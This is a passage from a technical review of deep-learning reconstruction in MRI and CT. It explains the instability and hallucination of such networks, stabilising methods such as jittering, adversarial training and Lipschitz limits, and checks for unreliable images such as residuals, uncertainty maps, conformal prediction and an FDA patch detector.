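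The guarantee is less useful for images. The number of network parameters in the theorem grows like ε⁻ᵈ, where ε is now the allowed approximation error. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ε⁻ᵈ is already ten billion, and describing a brain scan probably takes far more than ten numbers. The inequality also concerns random noise, so it does not limit the error from a worst-case perturbation of the same size. Finally, the assumption that each solution gives different data fails for undersampled MRI whenever two realistic images differ only by an element of the kernel.

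## What makes networks more stable, and what does it cost?

The simplest remedy is jittering, which means adding random noise to the training measurements. Genzel and colleagues draw fresh noise each time they feed an example to the network and vary its strength between zero and a chosen maximum. Each correct image is therefore paired with many slightly different measurements, and the training loss is lower when the network returns nearly the same image for all of them.

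### The inverse crime

In research on inverse problems, an "inverse crime" is a recovery that looks perfect only because the measurements are simulated and free of noise. For the two-pixel camera, multiplying the second measurement by 100 works perfectly on noiseless data but fails when the data contain noise of 0.01. Training only on noiseless data does not penalize a network for learning such a rule.

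Genzel and colleagues point out that training sets made from real scans can have this flaw too. Researchers usually compute the target image from a complete scan and then delete part of k-space to create the input. Both contain the scanner's noise, so the network trains only on measurements that agree exactly with the noisy target.

To test the effect, they trained two versions of the unrolled network ItNet on handwritten digits, one with jittering and one without. The error of the version without jittering rose sharply at about 15 per cent worst-case noise. This is a lot of noise, and the published curve is for a single digit, so the test does not show how much jittering matters at lower noise levels. In a CT test with only 1 per cent worst-case noise, however, a U-Net trained without jittering amplified almost invisible distortions in the crude image, and the version trained with jittering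 did clearly better.

Jittering is not always enough. AUTOMAP failed in the 2020 tests even though its training data contained noise.

### How much noise to add

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, worked out when jittering gives the best possible protection. They began with denoising, where the forward operator changes nothing and the only task is to remove noise. In their model, every true signal lies in a known d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space, and the method must be linear. They looked for the method with the lowest average of

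max ‖Ψ(y + e) − x‖² over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε

When d is large, the best method projects the data onto the subspace and multiplies the result by a factor α below 1. If the signal has an energy (squared size) of 1 and s is the energy of the random noise within the subspace, then for ε below 1

α = (1 − ε·√(s/(1 + s − ε²))) / (1 + s)

Its average squared error without a worst-case disturbance is s/(1 + s − ε²). This error increases with ε, so protection against stronger disturbances always reduces accuracy when they are absent.

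The table shows the trade-off for s = 0.1. The worst-case errors follow from the same model, in which a disturbance increases the error most when it points in the same direction as the existing error. The ordinary method always uses α = 0.91.

| Disturbance energy ε² | Best α | Error without disturbance | Worst-case error, ordinary method | Worst-case error, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
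| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.100 | 0.347 | 0.331 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.125 | 0.639 | 0.570 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.167 | 0.892 | 0.749 |

For ε² = 0.3, the robust method cuts the worst-case error by about 11 per cent but raises the ordinary error by about 37 per cent. The benefit is small because the ordinary denoiser is already stable, since it shrinks every disturbance slightly.

Krainovic and colleagues prove that jittering leads to exactly this robust method if the added noise has the right strength. In the example with ε² = 0.1, the added noise needs an energy of about 0.12 within the subspace. Random noise spreads over all n dimensions, so if the subspace makes up 1 per cent of them, the total energy must be about 12. Protecting against a small, well-aimed disturbance therefore requires much stronger random noise in training.

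For other forward operators, the linear method that jittering favours multiplies a pattern with singular value σ by

σ / (σ² + κ)

where κ is the variance of the noise in each measurement, including the added noise, divided by the variance of each component of the signal. This is Tikhonov regularisation with λ = κ, so stronger noise in training dims weakly measured patterns more.

Jittering is not quite optimal when the singular values differ. Krainovic and colleagues conjecture a formula for the best linear method in this case. In their simulations, jittering performed almost as well as this method.

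Krainovic and colleagues also conclude that training on real data helps somewhat, because such data often contain slight noise. This is compatible with the warning by Genzel and colleagues, which concerns different data. In the model used by Krainovic and colleagues, the noise affects the measurements but not the target image. The benefit disappears when the target is an image computed from the same noisy scan.

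### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts harmful disturbances into the training data directly. It tries to solve a min-max problem:

minimise, over the network's weights, the average of max ‖Ψ(y + e) − x‖² over ‖e‖ ≤ ε

For each example, the computer searches for the disturbance e that increases the current network's error the most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the disturbed measurement.

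Krainovic and colleagues compared this approach with jittering and standard training on denoising photographs, deblurring photographs and reconstructing MRI scans. For MRI, they trained a U-Net with 480,000 weights on about 31,000 single-coil knee slices at fourfold acceleration and tested it on about 7,000 others. The disturbances contained up to 3 per cent of the energy of the measurements, or about 17 per cent of their size.

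The networks with standard training were fairly robust in denoising but more sensitive in deblurring and MRI. In published examples, a disturbance about 5 per cent the size of the measurements visibly damaged the MRI reconstruction, and one of about 3 per cent did the same in deblurring.

Jittering made the networks more robust in denoising, deblurring and MRI. In denoising, it was as robust as adversarial training and gave a lower error on undisturbed images, but it was less robust than adversarial training in the other two tasks. Jittering also tended to produce smoother images at higher disturbance levels, so part of its stability comes from suppressing fine detail.

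Adversarial training takes far more computing time than standard training because every search step requires another pass through the network. With ten search steps, training takes roughly ten times as long. Jittering takes about as much computing time as standard training.

Adversarial training does not guarantee stability, because its search for the worst disturbance can miss it. Krainovic and colleagues used the same kind of search to train and test the networks, so a different search might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

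*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) considers an imagined adversary that shifts the whole distribution of the data, rather than disturbing each measurement within a fixed limit. The shift is limited in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It can affect images and measurements jointly or be restricted to one part of their relationship. The framework gives explicit upper bounds on the average error under the worst such shift, and the trained methods were more robust than the baselines in tests that included deblurring and CT. The bounds cover some forms of distribution shift as well as noise, but they limit only the average error, so the error in a single patient's image could still be much larger.

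### Smoothing and purification

Randomised smoothing leaves the original network as it is and averages its outputs over many noisy copies of the same measurement:

Ψₛ(y) = average of Ψ(y + w) over random Gaussian noise w

Jittering adds noise only during training, whereas smoothing adds it each time someone uses the network. Krainovic and colleagues describe smoothing as very successful for classifiers, where it guarantees, for any original network, that no disturbance below a certain size can change the label.

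The guarantee is much weaker for images. If every output lies within a distance B of some fixed image and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed map has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.8·B/σ. For 256 by 256 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, B can be 128. With σ = 0.1, the bound is about 1,000, which still allows severe instability.

Smoothing also leaves a linear map unchanged, because the random errors cancel in the average, so the exact inverse for the two-pixel camera remains just as unstable. Averaging can soften an abrupt jump in a network's output, but it cannot remove the steep slope that an accurate inverse must have.

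Liang and colleagues' SMUG method applies smoothing inside the steps of an unrolled network instead of to the whole network. Smoothing makes reconstruction slower, because the network or parts of it must run once for each noisy copy of the input.

Diffusion purification cleans the input before a network reconstructs the image. It adds noise to a crude image to mask any harmful disturbance, and then a diffusion model removes the noise. *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification* proposes this for MRI and fine-tunes the reconstruction network on purified images, which avoids the computationally demanding min-max problem.

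Noise can hide a disturbance, but the mathematical protection is limited. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel and the disturbance has a total size of 0.01, the disturbance can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 4 percentage points, whatever the diffusion model does next. But changing every pixel of a 256 by 256 image by only 0.004 gives a disturbance of size 1, a hundred times larger.

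In practice, purification may still remove larger disturbances because they do not look like anatomy. But the added noise can also hide faint real details, which the diffusion model may replace with typical tissue. Diffusion models can also be sensitive to disturbances, as tests by Han and colleagues showed.

### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

A network's architecture can limit how much the network amplifies differences between inputs, whatever weights it learns in training. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers, which bounds this amplification, is at most the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers that each amplify differences by a factor of at most 1.5 can together amplify them by at most about 58. If no layer amplifies differences, the constant of the whole chain is at most 1.

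Limiting a map's Lipschitz constant to 1 loses too much accuracy when the problem is ill-conditioned. The two-pixel images (1, 0) and (1, 1) have measurements only 0.01 apart, so such a map must return outputs at most 0.01 apart, losing at least 99 per cent of the difference between the images, as the accuracy-stability theorem predicts.

An unrolled network needs a different calculation because it uses the measurements at every step. Chouzenoux, Della Valle and Pesquet (2021), in *Inversion of Integral Models*, analysed such a network for one-dimensional problems. In simplified form, each layer computes

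xₙ = R(Wxₙ₋₁ + s·Aᴴy)

where s is the step size and R never increases the distance between two inputs. If W multiplies every distance by at most w < 1, the effects of a change in y add up over the layers to at most

s·(1 + w + w² + …) = s/(1 − w)

times the change in Aᴴy. For patterns that the instrument barely detects, only the regularisation in W keeps w below 1. With a simple Tikhonov term of strength τ and a small enough step, the limit becomes 1/τ, which is 10 for τ = 0.1. A stronger term gives more stability but suppresses more of the weakly measured detail.

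Chouzenoux and colleagues derive a sharper bound that covers layers with different learned settings, and they calculate the constants after training. They note that their network is not guaranteed to regularise the problem in the classical sense, so the bound limits the network's sensitivity but not its error.

A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent hallucination either, since the detail-transfer theorem is strongest for stable maps.

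**Learned convex regularisers.** Another approach learns the regulariser R from examples but keeps it convex, so the computer can reliably find the lowest value of

½‖Ax − y‖² + R(x)

Convexity of the regulariser R does not by itself make the reconstruction stable, because R might be flat in a direction in the kernel of the forward operator. If R curves upwards in every direction at least as strongly as ½μ‖x‖², the Lipschitz constant of the reconstruction is at most 1/(2√μ), the same bound as for Tikhonov regularisation of that strength.

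A convex regulariser discourages the method from inventing sharp details, but it also favours blurred compromises between plausible images. A convex function's value at the average of two images is never higher than the average of its values at the two images, and a regulariser assigns lower values to more plausible images. If a scan with a tumour and an otherwise identical scan without one are rated equally plausible, their average, which shows the tumour at half intensity, must therefore be rated at least as plausible.

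### Convergence is not stability

Many recent guarantees concern plug-and-play methods. As Heckel and colleagues explain, these alternate between a step that improves the fit to the data and a trained denoiser D. A common version repeats

xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ − γ·Aᴴ(Axₖ − y))

The same denoiser can work with different instruments without retraining. But its training only covers cleaning an image once, and repeated passes can make the image worse and worse.

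*LipsAM* (2026), a paper on audio recovery, lists three conditions that researchers use to prove that such algorithms converge:

- The denoiser is firmly non-expansive, a slightly stronger condition than never increasing the distance between two inputs.
- The part that the denoiser removes, x − D(x), changes by less than x does.
- The denoiser takes a downhill step on some function of the image, so D(x) = x − ∇G(x).

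An algorithm can converge and still be unstable. Convergence means that the image settles down as the algorithm runs longer on the same measurements, while stability concerns how the image responds when the measurements change. For example, a "denoiser" that returns its input unchanged meets all three conditions, and with a suitable step size the algorithm then converges to the exact inverse for the two-pixel camera, which is unstable.

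Even convergence is hard to guarantee for a powerful denoiser. The review *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) explains that the usual approach is to add a penalty to the training loss when the Lipschitz constant is too large. The penalty discourages large constants but does not rule them out, so plug-and-play algorithms occasionally diverge.

Other work builds the limit into the network. *Prompting Lipschitz-constrained network for multiple-in-one sparse-view CT reconstruction* (2025) does this for CT with few projection angles, again to make the algorithm converge. *Self-supervised Deep Hyperspectral Inpainting* (2025) fills gaps in images with many colour bands. Limiting each layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 made its algorithm converge and only slightly reduced image quality, but it also required removing some connections between layers. *Plug-and-Play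 Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers* (2026) also uses the architecture to ensure convergence, so the result does not depend on successful training.

### Keeping a powerful denoiser from collapsing

In *Stabilizing Deep Reconstruction Operators with Contractive Anchoring*, Sinha, Mukherjee and Chaudhury (2026) keep the existing denoiser and control the algorithm around it. They found that image quality often rises during the early steps, peaks and then collapses. Stopping at the peak would avoid the collapse, but the peak is hard to recognise without the true image.

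Their method uses a second, weaker reconstruction step S as an anchor. S is a contraction, which means that it brings any two images closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating S therefore always leads to the same image p. For each step T of the powerful method, the algorithm calculates the stability index

‖T(x) − p‖ / ‖x − p‖

If the index is at most 1, the step does not move the image further from p, so the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the mixture (1 − θ)T(x) + θS(x), with the smallest θ that brings the index down to 1. The distance from p therefore never grows, so the images cannot diverge.

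The anchor's own denoiser takes a downhill step on a learned convex function. This design makes it a contraction whatever its filters learn, so training needs no penalty to enforce this.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on deblurring and on increasing image resolution. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels for photographs with motion blur. The final values are those after 10,000 steps.

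| Denoiser | Original method, peak | Original method, final | With anchor, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | 27.53 | Diverged | 28.77 |
| DiffUNet | 29.20 | 23.12 | 29.61 |
| GS-DRUNet | 30.56 | 25.72 | 30.70 |
| MMO | 27.68 | 22.43 | 29.09 |

MMO collapsed without the anchor even though its designers had trained it to satisfy a convergence condition. With the anchor, all four methods ended above their original peaks. In one test with a different blur, where MMO was already stable, the anchor lowered its PSNR slightly, from 27.93 to 27.90. The anchor also adds about 20 per cent to computing time.

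The anchor, which is the provably contractive method, reached 28.71 dB when used alone, about 2 dB below the best combination. Its mean squared error was therefore nearly 60 per cent higher. When the task was to double the resolution, the gap was 1.15 dB.

The proof for the combined method guarantees only that the images stay within a fixed distance of p. When Sinha and colleagues used an anchor from very early in training, p was a poor image and the quality still collapsed. The guarantee also allows a small change in the measurements to produce a very different image within the allowed distance.

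The anchor's response to the measurements is bounded, but the bound can be large. With the published settings, the contraction factor lies between 0.9 and 0.99. If the forward operator is linear, this implies that the anchor's Lipschitz constant is at most about 12 for a factor of 0.9 and about 130 for a factor of 0.99. The researchers did not search for worst-case disturbances, so their experiments show that the algorithm no longer collapses but not how sensitive its final image is to the data.

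### Mixing the finished images

*Regularizing Instabilities in Image Reconstruction Arising from Learned Denoisers* (Nayak, 2022) instead takes a weighted average of two finished images, one from a classical reconstruction and one from a learned reconstruction. The learned image's weight shrinks to zero as the noise disappears. This makes the method a "convergent regularisation", meaning that its output approaches a chosen noise-free solution as the noise approaches zero.

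In undersampled single-coil MRI, that solution is the zero-filled image, so under the guarantee the network contributes nothing in the limit. At a realistic noise level, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 and a fixed weight of 0.1 can still multiply a disturbance by about 100.

Nayak also describes null space networks, which can add only patterns from the kernel to a stable classical reconstruction. As the noise goes to zero, the method recovers every image whose kernel part matches the network's prediction. For any other image, the network may add false detail that agrees perfectly with the measurements.

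### Stabilisers and their price

Evangelista and colleagues place a classical step, which they call a stabiliser, in front of the network. It shrinks a disturbance of size ‖e‖ to C·‖e‖, where C is below 1. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of L, the stability constant of the whole method is at most L·C. For example, if L = 50 and C = 0.01, the stability constant is at most 0.5.

The stabiliser can also erase differences between real images. If it gives the same output for two images, no later network can distinguish them, so the method's worst error is at least half the distance between the images. In the experiments, the stabiliser consists of three steps of an iterative algorithm for Tikhonov regularisation.

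Networks can also be trained to imitate Tikhonov reconstructions, so true images are not needed as targets. The resulting networks have much of Tikhonov regularization's stability, along with its blur.

They tested these ideas by deblurring 1,111 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Without noise, the largest error of a network trained on noiseless data was about 8. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised it to about 102, an average pixel error of roughly 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the stabiliser doubled the largest error without noise to about 16 but kept it below 17 with noise.

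In a second experiment, they trained the networks at a noise level of 0.025 and tested them at several levels. The table gives the approximate largest error, calculated from their published accuracy and stability constants.

| Method | No noise | Noise 0.025 | Noise 0.060 | Noise 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with noise | 14.1 | 14.7 | 20.8 | 41.0 |
| The same with a stabiliser | 16.5 | 17.0 | 19.8 | 36.4 |
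| Network imitating Tikhonov | 21.7 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 28.9 |
| The same with a stabiliser | 23.8 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 29.3 |
| Tikhonov regularisation | 21.1 | 21.5 | 23.4 | 30.1 |

The ordinary noise-trained network is the most accurate at the noise level it was trained for. On the published curve of error against noise, the stabilised version overtakes it at a noise level of about 0.055, and the methods based on Tikhonov regularisation overtake it at about 0.07. The best method therefore depends on how far the noise in use may exceed the noise in training.

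A network with a lower stability constant can still have a higher total error. Adding a stabiliser to the network that imitates Tikhonov regularisation lowers its constant at every noise level but, by these figures, slightly raises its total error at every level. The experiments used random noise, not worst-case disturbances, and a deblurring problem with a trivial null space, so the numbers may not carry over to MRI.

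A classical method can be nearly as accurate as a network. In the knee tests by Genzel and colleagues without added noise, the average error of carefully tuned total variation minimisation was only 0.2 percentage points higher than the U-Net's and 1.3 points higher than ItNet's, although the classical method was less robust than both.

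## How can an unreliable image be recognised without the true one?

Two objects produce the same measurements if their difference lies in the kernel of the measurement operator. Any check that uses only the measurements and the network therefore gives the same result for both, although the image may be right for one object and wrong for the other. A check can directly detect errors that contradict the measurements, but detecting the rest requires assumptions about which images are likely, or evidence from earlier scans.

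### Checking the residual

The simplest check is to apply the forward operator A to the reconstruction x̂ and compare the result with the recorded data y. The difference, Ax̂ − y, is called the residual, and for a correct image it should be about as large as the noise. In a scan with 16,384 measurements and noise of 0.01 in each, the norm of the residual should therefore be about 1.28. A much larger residual means that the image does not fit the data or that the assumed operator is wrong.

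A small residual is weaker evidence that the image is correct. If the two-pixel camera photographs the object (1, 0) and the network returns (1, 1), the second pixel is completely wrong but the residual is only 0.01. In the larger scan, a false detail that changes the measurements by 0.1 in total would raise the residual from 1.28 to about 1.284, which is within its normal random variation. A false detail in the kernel doesn't change the residual at all.

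Some methods, such as Deep MRI and single-coil zero-filling, produce images that match any recorded data exactly, so the images pass a check against those data even if they are badly damaged or the patient moved. Scans with many coils can provide more measurements than the image has pixels, and movement may then cause a mismatch with the data that no still image can remove.

Iagaru and colleagues suggest using the pasting method from their MRI tests to check a particular feature, such as a cyst that may be false or a tumour that may be missing. The user pastes the kernel part of a suitable detail, or of a patch of normal tissue, into the reconstruction. If the altered image still looks realistic, it is another possible answer, and the measurements are not enough to tell which of the two images is correct. If the alteration looks unnatural, the measurements contain evidence about the feature.

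They tried this on satellite images. In one case, they could realistically change the apparent condition of some buildings without affecting the low-resolution image, so no method could determine the condition from that image alone. In another, they tried to remove a group of houses but only blurred them, which means the houses were visible in the data. The test requires a known, linear forward operator and a person to judge realism. It shows that an alternative is possible, but not how likely it is.

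### Comparing two reconstructions

A hospital could also reconstruct the same data with a classical method and look for differences between the two images. Buğday and colleagues tested this on disturbances they had designed to add a false line to knee and brain images. For each scan, with and without the disturbance, they compared the network's image with one from total variation minimisation, using PSNR, structural similarity and a normalised root mean squared error.

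The scores for disturbed and undisturbed scans overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could reliably separate them. The only partial exception was structural similarity for the U-Net's multi-coil brain images. The scores probably overlapped because the two methods produce different textures across the whole image, which hides the effect of a small false detail on an overall score. Comparing small regions might work better, but the study did not test that.

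The researchers chose not to train a network to detect the disturbances, because attackers have repeatedly found ways around such detectors. That matters less when no one is attacking a hospital's scans, but a detector trained on artificial disturbances might still miss errors in ordinary scans.

### Splitting the error in two

In *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021) separate errors that the measurements can expose from errors that they cannot. They choose a minimum singular value and use it to divide every image into two parts. The measurable part contains the patterns with singular values above the minimum, which a simple formula can recover stably from the data. The other part contains the weaker patterns and everything in the kernel. With a minimum of 0.1, the first pixel of the two-pixel camera belongs to the measurable part and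 the second to the other.

This gives two "hallucination maps":

- The measurable map subtracts the stable estimate from the measurable part of the reconstruction. It needs no true image, but it can also reflect differences in how the two calculations handle noise.
- The kernel map subtracts the kernel part of the true image from the kernel part of the reconstruction. It therefore requires a reference image. Without one, a user could only compare the kernel part with what some assumed set of images makes likely.

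For a method that enforces data consistency, the first map is nearly blank and most of the interesting errors are in the second. The kernel map is by definition zero wherever the reconstruction's kernel part is zero, so it is blank for the zero-filled image even if that image lacks real details.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the kernel maps on simulated single-coil MRI at threefold acceleration. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 adult brain images and tested it on 69 adult images and 69 images from children with epilepsy. They also added phase errors to the test data to imitate a faulty model of the scanner. Ordinary error maps mixed the effects of the phase errors with the false structures the network had added, whereas the kernel maps isolated those structures.

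On adult brains, the U-Net reconstructed the regions marked by the maps better than total variation minimisation or an untrained network did. On the children's brains, it produced false structures, and its structural similarity in the marked regions was lower than the untrained network's. A developer can therefore use the maps to see how distribution shift affects the unmeasured part of an image, but a radiologist with a new patient can't compute them without the true image.

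### Estimating the error from the noise

Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, can calculate an average error without the true image if the noise is well understood. Suppose r is a noisy image equal to the true image x plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of N pixels. A denoiser f returns f(r). As Kitichotkul, Metzler and colleagues (2020), in *SUREMap*, write it, the estimate is

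‖r − f(r)‖²/N − σ² + 2σ²·div f(r)/N

The first term measures how much the denoiser changed its input, and the second subtracts the change that removing the noise should cause. The divergence, div f(r), sums how strongly each output pixel responds to a change in the same input pixel. It corrects for noise the denoiser has copied into its output.

Two extreme denoisers show how the formula works. If f returns its input unchanged, the first term is zero and div f(r)/N is 1, so the estimate is −σ² + 2σ² = σ², which is the correct mean squared error. If f always returns a black image, the divergence is zero, so the estimate is the mean squared brightness of r minus σ². On average, this equals the mean squared brightness of x, which is also the correct error.

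Adding a tiny random change to the input and running the network again gives an estimate of the divergence. This takes little computation, but the divergence measures only average sensitivity. A map that amplifies one pattern in an image by 100 and does not respond to the other 65,535 has a divergence of only about 0.0015 per pixel, although it is highly unstable in one direction.

Edupuganti, Mardani and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep MRI Reconstruction*, applied SURE to knee scans by treating the artefacts of undersampling as noise. These artefacts are not naturally random, so the team divided each recorded frequency by its probability of being sampled, which makes the crude image equal the true one when averaged over many random sampling patterns. They reported that SURE approximated the true error well. However, they estimated the noise variance σ² from the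 difference between the crude image and the network's output. This assumes that the output is nearly correct, which they found reasonable only when the undersampling was not very strong.

Kitichotkul and colleagues found that, even after this correction, the artefacts had a clear structure, whereas the standard formula requires noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. They instead used a reconstruction algorithm that keeps the remaining error close to Gaussian noise of known strength, and adapted the formula to it. *SMRD* (2023), which uses SURE with a diffusion model, also warns that undersampling can break the noise assumption.

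Their method produces a map of the estimated error. In examples that included an MRI scan with 25 per cent of the data, the maps closely matched the true errors in shape and size. But they were reliable only when averaged over fairly large areas, and the researchers chose patches of 48 by 48 pixels. A lesion of 5 by 5 pixels fills about 1 per cent of such a patch, so the map could easily fail to show that the lesion had disappeared.

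### Disagreement among samples

Another approach is to produce several reconstructions from the same data and see where they differ. Edupuganti and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that converts the crude image into a range of possible short codes. They drew random codes from this range, turned each into an image and made it match the measurements. They then mapped the variance of each pixel across these images to show uncertainty. Training the network to make images look realistic increased the variance, while repeating the network and measurement-matching steps reduced it.

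An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, can serve the same purpose. Disagreement is a useful warning because at most one of two conflicting images can be right. Agreement is less informative because the mean squared error of a set of samples is their variance plus the squared error of their average, and only the variance can be measured without the true image. If every sample gives a pixel the value 0.8 and the true value is 0.2, the variance is zero but the squared error is 0.36.

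An uncertainty map can miss a rare detail even when the generative model has the right probabilities. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a certain detail in the kernel, and that an ideal model shows it in one sample in 1,000. For a patient who has the detail, there is a 98 per cent chance that none of 20 samples will show it, in which case the uncertainty map will not indicate that it might be there.

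Samples that agree closely can still share a false detail, according to the theorem of Iagaru and colleagues on unavoidable false details. For example, their digit network turned a 4 into a 9. They computed the measurements that the false 9 would produce and added 50 different noise patterns. All the resulting images were closer to the 9 than to the true 4 in the area where the digits differ, so the false 9 would have passed a test of stability under noise.

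They also warn that a diffusion model may produce samples unlike any real image, in which case the variance can understate the risk. Ensembles have a similar weakness if their members learn from the same incomplete training set. In the study by Han and colleagues, disturbances transferred between networks, which suggests that separately trained networks can also fail together.

### Interval neural networks

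An interval neural network calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If an input lies between 2 and 3 and a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 1.8 and 3.3. Each layer passes its lower and upper bounds to the next, so the final image has a range for every pixel, and a wide range is a sign that the pixel may be unreliable.

In *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020) added such ranges to the later layers of networks they had already trained. The additional training penalises ranges that exclude the true pixel value and, less heavily, wide ranges. The original prediction always stays inside the range, but the true value may fall outside it.

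The tests compared the method with dropout and a variance network, on noise removal from photographs and on CT scans with 30 degrees of angles missing. Dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. A variance network learns to predict its own squared error.

For the "disturbed" tests, the researchers optimised small changes to the input that damaged a square region of the output. For the "unfamiliar" tests, they replaced the usual noise in half of each photograph with a different kind, or added the silhouette of a dove to the CT images. The table shows the correlation between the change in each warning score and the location of the damage or unfamiliar content, where 1 is perfect.

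| Method | Photographs, disturbed | Photographs, unfamiliar | CT, disturbed | CT, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Dropout | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Variance network | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Interval networks did best in three of the four tests. But these correlations depend on comparing the scores before and after the change, and a hospital would have only one version of the scan. They are also not detection rates. All the CT test images came from a single patient, and the disturbances were not designed to evade the warning scores.

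### What conformal prediction promises

None of these scores has a guaranteed error rate. Conformal prediction can add one by calibrating a score on earlier scans whose true images are known. Suppose a hospital has 99 such scans and a method that predicts an error range for each image:

1. For each scan, the hospital calculates the factor by which it must stretch the predicted range to cover the actual error.
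2. It sorts the 99 factors and takes the 90th smallest.
3. It stretches the range for each new scan by that factor.

If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, its factor is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the stretched range has at least a 90 per cent chance of covering the error. The proof works for any network and any score, although a poor score makes the ranges very wide.

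The guarantee is an average over similar cases and does not apply to each patient. If 5 per cent of patients have a tumour, the ranges could fail for all of them and still reach 90 per cent overall by holding for about 95 per cent of the others. Some versions guarantee only that the ranges cover 90 per cent of the pixels on average. In a 256 by 256 image, this allows errors in more than 6,500 pixels, and a small lesion may occupy only 25.

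The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because the new scan is no longer equally likely to have each rank. Suppose the factors at the first hospital are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the chosen factor is about 0.9. If a new scanner doubles the factors, they are spread between 0 and 2, and coverage falls from about 90 per cent to about 45 per cent. Recalibration can restore the guarantee, but it requires complete reference scans from the new scanner.

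The displayed image may contain a false vessel even when a range covers the truth. The radiologist can then see from the range that the vessel might be absent, but only if the range is narrow enough to be informative elsewhere.

### A detector from the US Food and Drug Administration

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches small patches of an image for false and missing details. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, developed the tool, but it does not represent FDA policy. It needs a reference image from a full scan, so it can test software before use but can't check a new patient's accelerated scan.

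The tool compares each patch with the same patch in the reference image, one band of spatial frequencies at a time. Agreement normally falls as details become finer. If it drops below a set level at too low a frequency, the tool flags the patch. The developers set this cut-off using examples that experts marked as hallucinations, or maps like those of Bhadra and colleagues.

Kc and colleagues tested two networks, SRGAN and SR-WGAN, that increase the resolution of CT images fourfold. Both were trained on smooth images, so sharp images differed from their training data. The MRI tests used four of the children's brain images from the earlier hallucination-map study.

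| Test | Method | PSNR (dB) | Flagged patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth images | Bicubic interpolation | 33.9 | 36.8% |
| | SRGAN | 36.7 | 3.7% |
| | SR-WGAN | 39.9 | 4.2% |
| CT, sharp images | Bicubic interpolation | 32.9 | 39.0% |
| | SRGAN | 33.7 | 6.5% |
| | SR-WGAN | 36.1 | 7.5% |
| MRI, full data | Inverse Fourier transform | 30.5 | 1.0% |
| MRI, threefold | Zero-filled image | 27.7 | 30.6% |
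| | U-Net | 28.2 | 21.9% |
| | Total variation | 28.1 | 21.4% |

Distribution shift increased the share of patches flagged for both CT networks. SR-WGAN had a better PSNR than SRGAN but more flagged patches, though Kc and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may explain part of the difference. The errors they found included one loop of bowel that appeared as two, and fat that had the brightness of air. The second error could mislead a radiologist, because air in an unexpected place can be a sign of disease.

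The share of flagged patches does not measure how many contain invented structures. Bicubic interpolation had by far the most flagged CT patches, although it mainly blurs an image. Kc and colleagues count excessive smoothing and lost details as hallucinations, whereas *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* excludes ordinary blurring and counts only meaningful content that the method has added or amplified. Hallucination rates from studies with different definitions are therefore not comparable.

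A medical officer who helped review the flagged MRI patches found some abnormality in most of them. But the tool missed some errors, including damaged folds in a brain image and several false CT details that it flagged only in neighbouring slices. The researchers did not measure what share of real errors it catches or how often it raises false alarms, which would require a large study with expert readers. The CT results also come from only one patient, and the examples used to set the cut-off came from the same patient's scans.

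The cut-off strongly affects which regions the tool flags. In a CT test with 36 projection angles, the tool flagged nothing at one setting. With a stricter cut-off and smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and comparison with the full scan confirmed errors in the bowel wall and muscle.

### Taking another measurement

If a doubtful detail lies in the kernel, only new data can directly show whether it is real. A second scan that records different frequencies may do this because it has a different kernel. Iagaru and colleagues reproduce a clinical example in which accelerated brain scans of two patients, processed with commercial software, contained marks that could be mistaken for disease. Other types of MRI scan from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, showed no lesions there. However, extra scans take up time that acceleration was meant to save.

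| Check | What it needs besides the scan | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | Forward operator and noise level | Conflict with the data | Details in or near the kernel |
| Pasted detail | Linear operator and a human judge | Whether a specific alternative fits the data | Alternatives nobody tries |
| Kernel map | True image | False content in the unmeasured part | Missing content if the method adds nothing there |
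| Stein's estimate | Gaussian error of known strength | Large average errors in a region | Small details and structured artefacts |
| Samples or ensembles | Several reconstructions | Details on which they disagree | Errors they share |
| Interval network | Additional training | Some disturbed or unfamiliar regions | Unknown, as no detection rate exists |
| Conformal prediction | Earlier scans with true images | A range with a known average success rate | Failures in rare groups or after a shift |
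| FDA patch detector | Full reference scan | Local false or lost details | Errors finer than its cut-off |
| Another measurement | More scan time | Details the first scan could not record | Details that neither scan records |

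## What evidence supports clinical use, and what do regulators require?

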